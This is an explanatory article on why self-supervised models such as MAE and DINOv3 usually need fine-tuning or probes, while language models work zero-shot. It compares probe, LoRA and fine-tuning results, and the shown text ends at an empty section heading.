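# Why self-supervised models still need fine-tuning, and when they work zero-shot

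## What do pre-training, fine-tuning and zero-shot use mean?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network receives part of an input, or an altered copy of it, and predicts something the data already contain, such as a missing word, a hidden patch of a photograph or the next stretch of a brain recording. Because no one has to label the data, this training can use very large collections of text, images or signals. It is usually the first stage, called pre-training, in making a foundation model, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling a tumour from healthy tissue.

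Some models can work without fine-tuning. A large language model can translate a paragraph or sort complaints by topic from a written instruction, with no labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot use. Most models pre-trained on images, brain signals or other measurements still need labelled examples before they can perform a task.

### Encoder, head and pretext task

An encoder is a network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, $h = f(x)$. The list is the representation of the input, and each number is a feature. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, compare encoding to the way astronomers reduce a raw spectrum to a few revealing quantities, except that training picks the features. A prediction head is a smaller network that turns $h$ into the answer a task requires. To sort inputs into categories, the head can be a single layer that produces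 one score per category.

The pretext task is the prediction problem, built from unlabelled data, that the network trains on. The answer is usually not useful in itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the early example of RotNet, which was trained to predict the random angle by which a photograph had been rotated. A network that predicts the angle correctly has learned something about which way up objects normally are.

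After pre-training, developers often discard the head. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained an image model called DINO with a three-layer head, then used only the encoder's output for later tasks. Language models like GPT-3 keep the head and use it to generate answers by predicting the next word, as they did in pre-training.

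### Four training objectives

A training objective defines a loss, a number that is small when the network's output is good. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss.

Masked prediction hides part of an input and trains the network to fill it in. For text, with $M$ as the set of hidden positions, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

which is small when the network gives high probability to the words that were really there. BERT, a language model from Google, learned this way. Pixels and voltages have no fixed vocabulary, so image and signal models often minimise the squared error $\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$ between the hidden piece and the guess $\hat{x}_i$.

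Next-token prediction works from left to right. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the network predicts each token from those before it:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The GPT models learned this way. A network trained on this loss can also generate text by choosing the next token, adding it to the input and repeating.

Contrastive learning compares whole inputs. The network receives two views of the same thing, for instance two crops of one photograph, and turns them into vectors $z$ and $z^+$. Other inputs give vectors $z_k^-$. Training pulls the matching pair together and pushes the others away:

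$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\text{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(z, z_k^-)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is a similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates matches from non-matches. Without non-matches, the encoder could map every input to the same point and achieve perfect agreement, a failure that researchers call collapse. With 255 non-matches, a collapsed encoder has a loss of log 256, about 5.5, which is no better than guessing.

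Self-distillation gets by without non-matches. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, receive different views $x'$ and $x$ of one image. Each outputs probabilities over $K$ categories that have no names and no labels behind them, and the student learns to match the teacher:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{teacher}}^{(k)}(x) \, \log P_{\text{student}}^{(k)}(x')$$

The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. In DINO, each update keeps at least 99.6 per cent of the teacher's previous weights. The model could still collapse, so Caron and colleagues prevent this with two opposing corrections to the teacher's output. Subtracting a running mean stops one category from dominating, and a low temperature stops the output from becoming uniform across all categories.

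Contrastive learning and self-distillation are joint-embedding methods, which train a network to give similar representations to two views of the same input. The choice of views therefore matters a great deal. Li, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models* that SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, needs an extensive search for the right crops and colour changes, and that no standard recipe exists for physiological signals or tables.

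Current models also mix objectives. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026) takes its losses from the later DINO models. Its training loss combines a self-distillation term, a masked-prediction term and two terms that regularise the features. The masked-prediction term trains the model to predict the teacher's output for a hidden patch rather than the patch's pixels.

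The border with supervised learning is blurry too. OpenAI's CLIP model applies the contrastive loss to 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which describes CLIP, lists four earlier papers on learning from images paired with text. Those papers called their methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively.

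### From no labels to full retraining

In zero-shot use, the user states the task, usually in words, and supplies no labelled examples. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to the input without changing the model's weights.

The nearest-neighbour method needs a labelled dataset but no further training. The encoder processes each labelled example once, and its outputs are stored. These outputs are called frozen features because the encoder's weights no longer change. A new input gets the most common label among the stored examples whose features are closest to its own. Caron and colleagues found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs.

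A linear probe is a single linear layer trained with labels on a frozen encoder's features. According to Balestriero and colleagues, it is the most popular test of a self-supervised encoder, partly because it takes little compute and partly because a linear layer can do so little by itself. A high score must therefore come mostly from the encoder's features.

Other methods add a small number of weights inside the network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it, $W = W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a square matrix of width $d$ and a correction of rank $r$, this reduces the number of trained weights by a factor of $d/(2r)$.

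Full fine-tuning changes every weight. It can adapt the model the most, but Zhao and Ting warn that it needs the most labels and can overwrite what the model learned in pre-training. It also takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the usual recipe goes through the training images 50 to 100 times.

These methods can rank encoders differently. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners", which introduced a masked-prediction model for images, argues that probe scores do not track fine-tuning scores because a linear layer misses features that are strong but not linear. Caron and colleagues reported that both scores vary widely with settings such as the learning rate. They added nearest neighbours partly because it has almost nothing to tune. The measured gain from fine-tuning therefore depends on which test of the frozen encoder is used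 as the baseline.

### Sorting sleep into five stages

A sleep laboratory, for example, might have overnight brain recordings that technicians cut into 30-second segments. They assign each segment to one of five stages: wake, REM (the stage of most vivid dreaming) or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. The laboratory might also have an encoder with 100 million weights, pre-trained on unlabelled recordings, that turns each segment into 768 numbers. This size is realistic, since the ViT-Base network that Caron and colleagues used for images has 85 million weights and also outputs 768 numbers.

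A linear probe needs one weight for each pairing of a feature with a stage, plus one offset per stage:

$$768 \times 5 + 5 = 3{,}845$$

That is about one weight for every 26,000 in the encoder. A single 768-by-768 matrix inside the encoder holds 589,824 weights. A rank-8 LoRA correction to that matrix has $2 \times 768 \times 8 = 12{,}288$ weights, 1/48 as many. If the laboratory corrects two such matrices in each of 12 layers, it trains 294,912 weights, and the five-stage head brings the total to 298,757.

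| Way of use | What the laboratory supplies | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A statement of the task | 0 |
| In-context examples | A few scored segments, in the input | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | A set of scored segments, stored | 0 |
| Linear probe | A set of scored segments | 3,845 |
| LoRA, as above | A set of scored segments | 298,757 |
| Full fine-tuning | A set of scored segments, ideally large | All 100 million, plus 3,845 in the head |

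One eight-hour night yields 960 scored segments. That is a modest amount of data for training 3,845 weights and very little for training 100 million, although fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained values rather than random ones.

The options in the first two rows take little work only if the model can use what the laboratory supplies, and this encoder can't. It returns 768 numbers, none of them marked "REM", and it has no input for an instruction or solved examples.

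### Two senses of zero-shot

Zero-shot on new data means doing the task the model was trained for, on a dataset it has not seen, without further training. This includes a network that learned sleep staging from one hospital's labels and then stages recordings from another hospital, even though its training was fully supervised. Zero-shot on a new task is a far stronger result, because the model does a kind of task it was not trained for, again without further training or examples. An example would be an encoder that was trained only to fill gaps in brain recordings and then named sleep stages correctly.

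Papers often use "zero-shot" for both unseen tasks and unseen datasets. In computer vision, the term traditionally meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues widened it to unseen datasets, which they treated as a stand-in for unseen tasks, though they acknowledged that the stand-in was weak. Reading house numbers from street photographs is a recognisable task, but they could not say what real task CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny photographs, measures. A good zero-shot score on CIFAR-10 is mostly evidence that the model can handle pictures from a different source.

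Some papers use "zero-shot" more loosely, for methods that leave the encoder unchanged even if they use labels. Balestriero and colleagues call the nearest-neighbour method "zero-shot k-NN validation", and *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (Altaheri, Karray and colleagues, 2025) classes linear probing as zero-shot too. Both methods need a labelled dataset, and the probe also needs training. Similarly, "without fine-tuning" doesn't always mean without labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) uses the phrase for an image model whose encoder stays frozen, but for many tasks a head on top of it still learns from labels.

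A model may also have been trained on labelled data before the user gets it. A base model has only been pre-trained, but most chat assistants have also had instruction tuning, which is supervised training on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its answer. When such an assistant carries out an instruction, it may already have been trained on that task, even if the task is new to the user.

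### Two kinds of few-shot learning

In most of machine learning, few-shot learning means updating weights by training on a handful of labelled examples. For example, Radford and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to frozen image features using 1 to 16 labelled images per category.

For language models, "few-shot" usually means in-context learning. In the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 solved examples into the model's input, followed by one unsolved case, without updating the model's weights. The model doesn't retain the examples, so the next user has to supply them again. Examples can help even when the instruction seems clear. Brown and colleagues point out that even a person asked for a table of 200-metre world records would be unsure what to put in it, and an example would settle that.

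The model may not learn anything in this process. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls the word "learn" misleading, since the examples may only indicate which of the skills from training the user wants. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns. A similar but weaker doubt applies when weights are updated, because a linear probe that succeeds with five examples per category also relies on distinctions the encoder already makes.

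### The puzzle

Language models need little or no training on labelled data for a new task. In 2020, GPT-3 could already translate and do three-digit arithmetic from examples in its input, and its successors do far more from an instruction alone. But Zhao and Ting judge that robust transfer is still uncommon outside language, even in vision. Among brain-signal models, Altaheri and colleagues found a "near-universal need for considerable fine-tuning".

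Many brain-signal models are transformers, like the language models, and learn from unlabelled recordings by predicting either masked parts of the signal or the next segment. These objectives closely copy those behind BERT and GPT, so a different, inferior training method does not explain why these models still need fine-tuning.

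## How well do self-supervised image features work without fine-tuning?

The gap between frozen and fine-tuned image models has narrowed greatly since 2021. That year, the best-known masked-prediction model for images scored 10 to 16 points lower on ImageNet with its encoder frozen than with fine-tuning. By 2025, DINOv3, a joint-embedding model, matched the best fine-tuned systems at finding and outlining objects with its encoder frozen. Better encoders and better ways of reading their features both contributed to this progress.

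### The masked autoencoder

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder, or MAE. Its encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

Pre-training removes 75 per cent of the patches at random, and the encoder processes only the 49 that remain. A small network, the decoder, receives the encoder's 49 output vectors plus a placeholder for each missing patch, marked with its position. It predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared error on those patches. After pre-training, developers discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole images.

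BERT typically hides only 15 per cent of the words in a text. Kaiming He and colleagues argue that a model should hide a much larger share of an image because neighbouring patches look alike. A model could fill a small hole by extending nearby lines and textures, without recognising any object.

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet validation images that encoders of three sizes each classified correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 categories.

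| Encoder | Weights | Linear probe on MAE | Full fine-tuning of MAE | Labels only, no pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 68.0 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | 75.8 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | 76.6 | 86.9 | 83.1 |

Fine-tuning MAE gives higher ImageNet accuracy than training a linear classifier on its frozen features, by 15.6 points for ViT-B, 10.1 for ViT-L and 10.3 for ViT-H. At every size, the frozen encoder does worse than the same network trained from scratch on labels, and the fine-tuned encoder does better. MAE's pre-training was clearly useful, but a linear classifier on the frozen features was not enough to realize the benefit.

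"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" (MAE) found that a little fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost by keeping the features frozen. A ViT-Large with a shorter pre-training run scored 73.5% with a linear probe. Training only the last of its 24 blocks along with the classifier raised accuracy to 81.0%, and training four to six blocks came close to the 84.9% reached by full fine-tuning. MoCo v3, a contrastive model of the same size, had higher linear probe accuracy than MAE but scored 2.6 points lower when the last four blocks of each were trained. The paper uses these results to argue against relying on linear probes alone.

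### Frozen features up to DINOv3

Joint-embedding models have gained much less from fine-tuning. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that fine-tuning brings "only modest improvements" over a linear probe and concludes that it is optional. Its successor, DINOv3, has 6.7 billion weights and was trained on 1.689 billion images. With a linear probe on the frozen encoder, it scores 88.4 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 86.9 per cent for the fine-tuned MAE.

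That comparison favors DINOv3, which has ten times as many weights as MAE's ViT-Huge, learned from more than a thousand times as many images, and was tested on larger images. MAE reaches 87.8 when fine-tuned on larger images. DINOv3's pre-training data also included ImageNet's training images, without their labels. The result shows that a model can reach this accuracy without fine-tuning, but not whether self-distillation works better than masked prediction under the same conditions.

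Comparing frozen encoders with each other is fairer. Siméoni trained linear probes on several of them for ImageNet and ADE20K, a dataset that assigns every pixel to one of 150 categories. The ADE20K score measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Frozen encoder | Pre-training data | ImageNet | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | Images with text | 89.3 | 38.9 |
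| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 89.1 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9 | 42.7 |

Models trained with text are still slightly better than DINOv3 at naming the main object in a photograph, but DINOv3 is much better at identifying which pixels belong to which object.

Size alone does not produce these results. Web-DINO, from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), also has 7 billion weights and learned from web images without any text. When its features are used to answer questions about images, it matches SigLIP 2 and beats DINOv2, but it trails the smaller DINOv2 on both tests in the table. One difference is that DINOv2's developers curated their training images and Web-DINO's did not.

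In long training runs of large models, the vectors for individual patches get worse even as the vector for the whole image improves. DINOv3 addresses this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. In one test, it raised the ADE20K score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2 to 88.0.

### Matching fine-tuned systems

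The strongest evidence that fine-tuning is sometimes unnecessary comes from object detection, where a system draws a box around each object and names it. Siméoni froze DINOv3 and trained a detector with 100 million weights on its features. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the detector scored 66.1, against 66.0 for the best fine-tuned rival, which had 2 billion trained weights. On a version of COCO with unusual image styles, the frozen system led 66.4 to 64.0.

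On ADE20K, the frozen encoder tied with the best fine-tuned system at 63.0, but the network on top of it had 927 million trained weights, more than all of MAE's ViT-Huge. With a single linear layer on top instead, the same encoder scored 55.9.

Results for depth estimation were mostly similar. Siméoni trained a depth predictor on synthetic images with known distances, again leaving DINOv3 frozen, and tested it on five sets of real photographs. The predictor had the lowest error on four of them. On the fifth, its average error was 25.6 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent for a fine-tuned model called DPT.

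Users can also benefit from smaller models, which Siméoni distilled from the 7-billion-weight model by training them to reproduce its outputs. The distilled ViT-Base, with 86 million weights, scores 89.3 on ImageNet with cleaned-up labels, about a point below the large model's 90.4. *CanViT* (2026) trained new linear probes on five of the smaller models and matched or exceeded Siméoni's figures for all five.

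*GramLoop* (2026) also starts from a frozen DINOv3. It adjusts the model's features at inference time to handle unfamiliar kinds of images, without retraining the encoder or the prediction head.

### Video models and larger probes

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies masked prediction to video but, unlike MAE, predicts an encoder's representation of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. Its frozen features do best where motion matters. On Something-Something V2, which contains short clips categorised by movement, V-JEPA 2 classifies 73.8 per cent correctly, against 70.1 per cent for DINOv3 applied to each frame separately. On Kinetics-400, where the objects in view are usually enough to identify the category, DINOv3 scores 87.8 per cent and V-JEPA 2 scores 83.3 per cent.

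Both figures come from a four-layer attentive probe rather than a linear one. This probe is a small transformer that learns from labels which patches and moments to weigh most heavily. When V-JEPA 2's developers tried a one-layer version, average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points. Siméoni notes that such a large probe makes the differences between encoders harder to see, because more of the result depends on the probe.

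*Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) describes testing the first V-JEPA model with an attentive probe, which is an attention layer and a classifier trained together on a frozen encoder. To test the video model on photographs, the developers repeated each one 16 times to make a still clip.

### How MAE's features go to waste

A linear probe for classification needs one vector per image, but a vision transformer produces one per patch. The usual solution is a class token, an extra vector that passes through the network with the patch vectors. In each block, the class token takes in a weighted average of the patch vectors, using weights, called attention, that the network computes for each image.

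Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, measured how evenly the class token spreads its attention. With $a_i$ as the share that goes to patch $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{196} a_i \log a_i$$

The entropy of the class token's attention reaches its maximum, log 196 or about 5.28, when every patch gets the same share. In MAE, the entropy stays close to that maximum in every block, so the class token gives object and background patches almost equal weight. In joint-embedding models, it drops in the later blocks as attention concentrates on fewer patches. Fine-tuning MAE for classification also makes it drop.

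MAE's class token is so unselective because it isn't trained to summarize the image. The loss depends only on the predicted patches, whereas joint-embedding methods such as DINO usually apply their loss to the class token itself.

The proposed remedy, Selective Aggregation, leaves the encoder frozen. It gives each patch vector $z_i$ a score $t(z_i)$ from a single linear function, then uses the scores to form a weighted average:

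$$z = \sum_i s_i z_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(t(z_i))}{\sum_j \exp(t(z_j))}$$

For ViT-Base this adds 769 weights to a probe that already has 769,000. Labels train both together.

Better averaging raised the frozen MAE's ImageNet accuracy from 67.8 to 71.6 per cent at ViT-Base size and from 77.0 to 78.1 at ViT-Huge. Of the joint-embedding models, DINOv2 gained 0.3 points and DINO lost 1.4. MAE's gains close about a quarter of the gap to He and colleagues' fine-tuned scores for ViT-Base and a ninth for ViT-Huge, so most of its shortfall on ImageNet must have another cause.

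Averaging helps far more when categories differ in small details. It raised the frozen ViT-Base MAE's accuracy from 45.8 to 65.9 per cent on 200 bird species, and from 31.8 to 58.8 per cent on makes of car. For CAPI, a newer masked model, accuracy on the birds rose from 25.9 to 79.7 per cent. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues tested only published models, with one training configuration of each, so they could not test how changes in training affect the spread of attention.

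### Prototype probes for bird calls

A better probe helps most with sound, which MAE can process as a spectrogram, an image with time along one axis and pitch along the other. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) pre-trained Bird-MAE on the spectrograms of 1.7 million bird sounds. A call usually fills only a small part of the spectrogram, so an average over all patches is mostly background.

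Their prototype probe looks for the best match instead. For each species $c$ it learns 20 vectors, called prototypes, from labelled recordings. It compares each prototype $p_{c,j}$ with every patch and keeps the highest cosine similarity:

$$s_{c,j} = \max_i \cos(p_{c,j}, z_i)$$

Each species' score is a weighted sum of these 20 similarities, with no negative weights, so one patch that closely resembles a known call can be enough to produce a high score.

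On recordings from the High Sierra in California, a linear probe on the frozen ViT-Large scored 12.4 in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right recordings for each species are ranked first. The prototype probe scored 50.0 and full fine-tuning 55.3. The prototype probe's gain of more than 37 points over the linear probe was the largest in the study, and Rauch and colleagues also used this dataset to tune their method. But the other seven datasets follow the same pattern, and fine-tuning beats the prototype probe by only about 3 points on average across all eight.

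The prototype probe improves on the linear probe because it compares patches one at a time, not because it has more weights (430,000 here, versus 21,000). A two-layer probe on averaged features has 535,000 weights and scored only 15.2.

Some encoders, however, score far below fine-tuning even with a better probe. With an MAE pre-trained on general audio, the prototype probe reached 20.9, less than half of the 43.1 from fine-tuning. With SimCLR, a contrastive model pre-trained on bird recordings, it raised the score only from 17.3 to 18.0, while fine-tuning reached 39.3. SimCLR's low frozen score also shows that contrastive training doesn't always yield features that work well without fine-tuning, although this SimCLR used a different network from Bird-MAE.

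### Repairing the last layers

Another part of MAE's problem is which layer the probe uses. In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2025) ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on the output of every block in several masked models. Accuracy peaked in the middle of the encoder and then fell. They argue that this happens because the decoder is too small to reconstruct the image alone, so the encoder's last blocks take over part of that work and lose features that help with recognition.

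An earlier result from He and colleagues fits this account. When they deepened MAE's decoder from one block to eight, linear-probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%. Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning can repurpose the encoder's last blocks.

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*. In a 12-block MAE, images began to cluster by category around blocks 9 and 10, and the clusters separated further after that. But their plots cover only 100 images from ten categories, and Alkin and colleagues report that the decline is worse in deeper networks. In both studies, MAE develops some class structure without labels.

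MIM-Refiner repairs the last blocks with more self-supervised training. It attaches a contrastive head to each block in the final third of the encoder and trains for another 20 to 30 passes through ImageNet. The loss pulls each image towards its nearest neighbour among recently processed images and pushes it away from the others in its batch.

For MAE's ViT-Huge, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 78.2 to 83.7 per cent and nearest-neighbour accuracy from 58.1 to 82.3. (The initial 78.2 is higher than He and colleagues' 76.6 partly because this probe could use the last four blocks.) The refined model scores about 3 points below full fine-tuning. The benefit is greatest when labels are scarce. With one labelled image per category, accuracy rose from 7.2 to 59.5 per cent, but with a tenth of ImageNet's labels it rose only from 81.2 to 82.1.

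This method changes the encoder itself, so its success does not prove that the original features were good and only needed a better probe. A test on data2vec 2.0, another masked model, suggests that most of the improvement came from the contrastive loss. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 48.0% before refinement to 80.7% with one contrastive head and 82.3% with twelve, which also drew on the middle blocks.

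### Which test predicts results elsewhere?

Probes and fine-tuning can rank models differently, so someone choosing an encoder needs to know which ranking to trust. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 models pre-trained on ImageNet by their performance on that dataset, using linear probes, nearest neighbours, and fine-tuning on all, 10 per cent or 1 per cent of the labels. They then compared these rankings with the models' rankings on eleven other datasets using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

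On average, the linear probe was the best predictor, at 0.85, just ahead of nearest neighbours at 0.84. If the user plans to fine-tune on the new dataset, the best predictor was instead fine-tuning on 10 per cent of ImageNet's labels, perhaps because the new datasets were also small. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, the test on which MAE looks strongest, agreed least with the other ImageNet tests.

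Marks and colleagues also found that much of the supposed contrast between masked and joint-embedding models comes from their architecture. Architecture (vision transformer or ResNet, an older convolutional design) explained more of the difference between a model's probe and fine-tuning scores than its training method did. Putting features on a common scale before probing also helped, especially for masked models. These findings concern how models rank, and they come from networks no larger than ViT-Base. A correlation of 0.85 does not show how many points fine-tuning would add.

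*Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen encoders with the same architecture, ViT-Base, by training probes on their features to sort emeralds into three grades of clarity. Performance was measured by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a stone of a given grade ranks above a stone of another grade, so random guessing would score 0.5. With a linear probe, an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet's labels scored 0.77, SigLIP 2 scored 0.74, MAE scored 0.64 and DINOv3 scored 0.63.

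The study used only 37 photographs, and 21 showed stones of the clearest grade. The best encoder's linear probe graded 22 stones correctly, one more than it would have by assigning every stone the clearest grade. MAE's score rose to 0.71 with a more flexible classifier, but the same classifier scored 0.69 on random numbers. The encoders were also pre-trained on different data. The study can't be used to rank training objectives, but it gives a reason to test DINOv3 on a specialised task before relying on its benchmark scores.

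### What frozen features can do without labels

All the classification, detection and segmentation scores above depend on labelled examples, even where the encoder never changed. GramLoop describes a 2026 method by Mohd Zakir and Ho that outlines objects using frozen DINOv3 features without any training, but the user must still supply a few example images with the objects already marked.

Some of Siméoni's tests need no labelled examples. Image retrieval ranks a collection by similarity to a query photograph. In a difficult version of a test of finding other views of the same Oxford landmarks, DINOv3 scored 60.7, against 32.7 for PEcore, the best text-trained model in that comparison. In object discovery, an algorithm groups similar patches to pick out an object. With DINOv3's features, it found one correctly in 66.1 per cent of the images in a standard set. Scores on this test have not risen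 steadily, since the original DINO scored 61.1 and DINOv2 only 55.6.

Video tracking is an intermediate case. The user outlines an object in the first frame, and the system carries the outline forward to the most similar patches in later frames. DINOv3 does this well without training on video, but the user's outline is a labelled example.

All three tasks need only a measure of similarity between patches or whole images, which a frozen encoder already provides. The output is a ranked list or a region, without a class label. To label a region "dog", the user has to supply labelled examples or align the features with text.

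## Why does the training objective decide what can be read out?

A model can fill in missing pixels accurately and still have features that a linear probe can't use. Squared pixel error depends mostly on whatever varies most from one image to the next, such as the brightness of the sky or the colour of a wall, which often reveals little about the objects in view. Joint-embedding methods, which don't have to reproduce pixels, keep what two altered views of an image have in common, so their success depends on the alterations, called augmentations.

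### High variance, little information

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, filtered photographs to find out which parts help with recognition. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. PCA orders the patterns by variance, which measures how much their weights differ between images. In ordinary photographs, the highest-variance patterns are broad areas of light and dark, and fine detail comes much later.

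They then trained a small network, with labels, to classify filtered images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. The network classified 45 per cent of test images correctly when the images kept only the highest-variance patterns, which made up 90 per cent of the pixel variance. It classified 55 per cent correctly when the images kept only the lowest-variance patterns, which made up 20 per cent. These two sets of patterns overlap, so useful information is not confined to the low-variance end. But removing the last 10 per cent of the variance lowered accuracy more than removing the first 80 per cent.

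The simplest autoencoder, with a linear encoder and decoder, amounts to PCA. If the encoder outputs $K$ numbers, the lowest squared error comes from keeping the $K$ patterns with the highest variance. Deep autoencoders can learn the other patterns, but they learn them last. Balestriero and LeCun tracked several patterns during training and found that the low-variance ones, which matter more for recognition, took exponentially longer to appear in the reconstructions. They argue that this is why MAE needs such long pre-training, with accuracy still rising after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

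Pixel error also doesn't reliably show which of two encoders is better. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories. One in each pair was trained only to reconstruct images, while the other was also trained to classify them from labels. At the same pixel error, classification accuracy ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent. An encoder can therefore reconstruct well and have useful features, but training it only to reconstruct did not produce those features.

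When images have no background, the best features for reconstruction also work well for classification, even if $K$ is only 20 per cent of the number of input values. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all increase the mismatch between the two tasks.

### Which components each method keeps

In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly what linear models learn under each objective. Their reconstruction model compresses an altered input to $k$ numbers and is trained to output the original. Their joint-embedding model turns two altered copies of an input into $k$ numbers each and is trained to minimise the difference between the two sets of numbers. To prevent collapse, its $k$ outputs must be uncorrelated and have a fixed size.

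Let $C$ be the covariance of the data, a matrix that records how the input values vary and vary together, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance that the augmentations add. If the augmentations leave each input unchanged on average, each model keeps the $k$ directions with the largest singular values in its matrix:

$$\text{reconstruction: } C\,(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2} \qquad \text{joint embedding: } (C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}\,C\,(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

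These expressions become much simpler if the data consist of independent components. For a component with variance $c$ in the data and variance $s$ from the augmentations, the scores are

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{c}{\sqrt{c+s}} \qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{c}{c+s}$$

and each model keeps the $k$ components with the highest scores.

The reconstruction score measures how much a component helps reduce the error. An altered value has variance $c+s$, of which $c$ comes from the original. The best linear estimate of the original reduces the squared error by $c^2/(c+s)$, which is the square of the score.

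The joint-embedding score measures agreement between views. After the model rescales a component to a total variance of 1, the average squared difference between two views is $2s/(c+s)$, which equals 2 minus twice the score. The augmentations therefore disturb the highest-scoring components least, relative to each component's size.

This rescaling is the main difference between the methods. If a component becomes ten times larger, $c$ and $s$ both grow a hundredfold. Its reconstruction score rises tenfold, while its joint-embedding score stays the same. A component can therefore displace others in a reconstruction model just because it is large.

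### An example with room for one component

Suppose images vary in lighting, which is irrelevant to the task, and in shape, which is useful. Lighting has a variance of 100 and shape 1. The augmentations change lighting a lot and shape very little, and the model can keep only one component.

| Component | $c$ | $s$ | Reconstruction score | Joint-embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 100 | 300 | 5 | 0.25 |
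| Shape | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The joint-embedding model keeps information about shape, while the reconstruction model keeps information about lighting and discards shape. A linear probe for shape would therefore fail on the reconstruction model, however many labels the probe was trained on.

Now suppose the augmentations barely change the lighting either, so that $s$ is 0.1 for both components. Lighting scores about 10 for reconstruction and 0.999 for joint embedding, and both models keep it. The same happens whenever the augmentations add equal variance to every component, because both scores then rise with $c$. This agrees with a proof by Balestriero and LeCun that training a linear autoencoder to remove uniform Gaussian noise does not affect how well its features work for classification.

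Stronger augmentation of the lighting would fix either model, but reconstruction needs far more of it. With shape unchanged, joint embedding discards lighting once the augmentation variance of lighting exceeds 10, while reconstruction does so only above 10,900.

### More data does not replace good augmentations

Supervised learning can overcome badly chosen augmentations with enough labelled data. Van Assel and colleagues proved that, as the number of labelled examples grows, a linear supervised model trained on noisy inputs approaches one trained on clean inputs, whatever the augmentations. For example, images with the same label are lit in many different ways, so the model can learn that lighting does not predict the label.

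Self-supervised models have no labels to correct them in this way. Even with unlimited data, both kinds recover the right features only if the augmentations disturb the irrelevant components enough. In the example above, more images would make the estimate of lighting's variance of 100 more accurate, but would not change the ranking. This may be a serious problem for brain recordings, where muscle activity can be much stronger than the signal of interest.

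Van Assel and colleagues illustrated the role of augmentations with small photographs obscured by heavy fog. When they added light fog to the augmentations of VICReg, another joint-embedding method, its features clustered more distinctly by category.

### When reconstruction is the better choice

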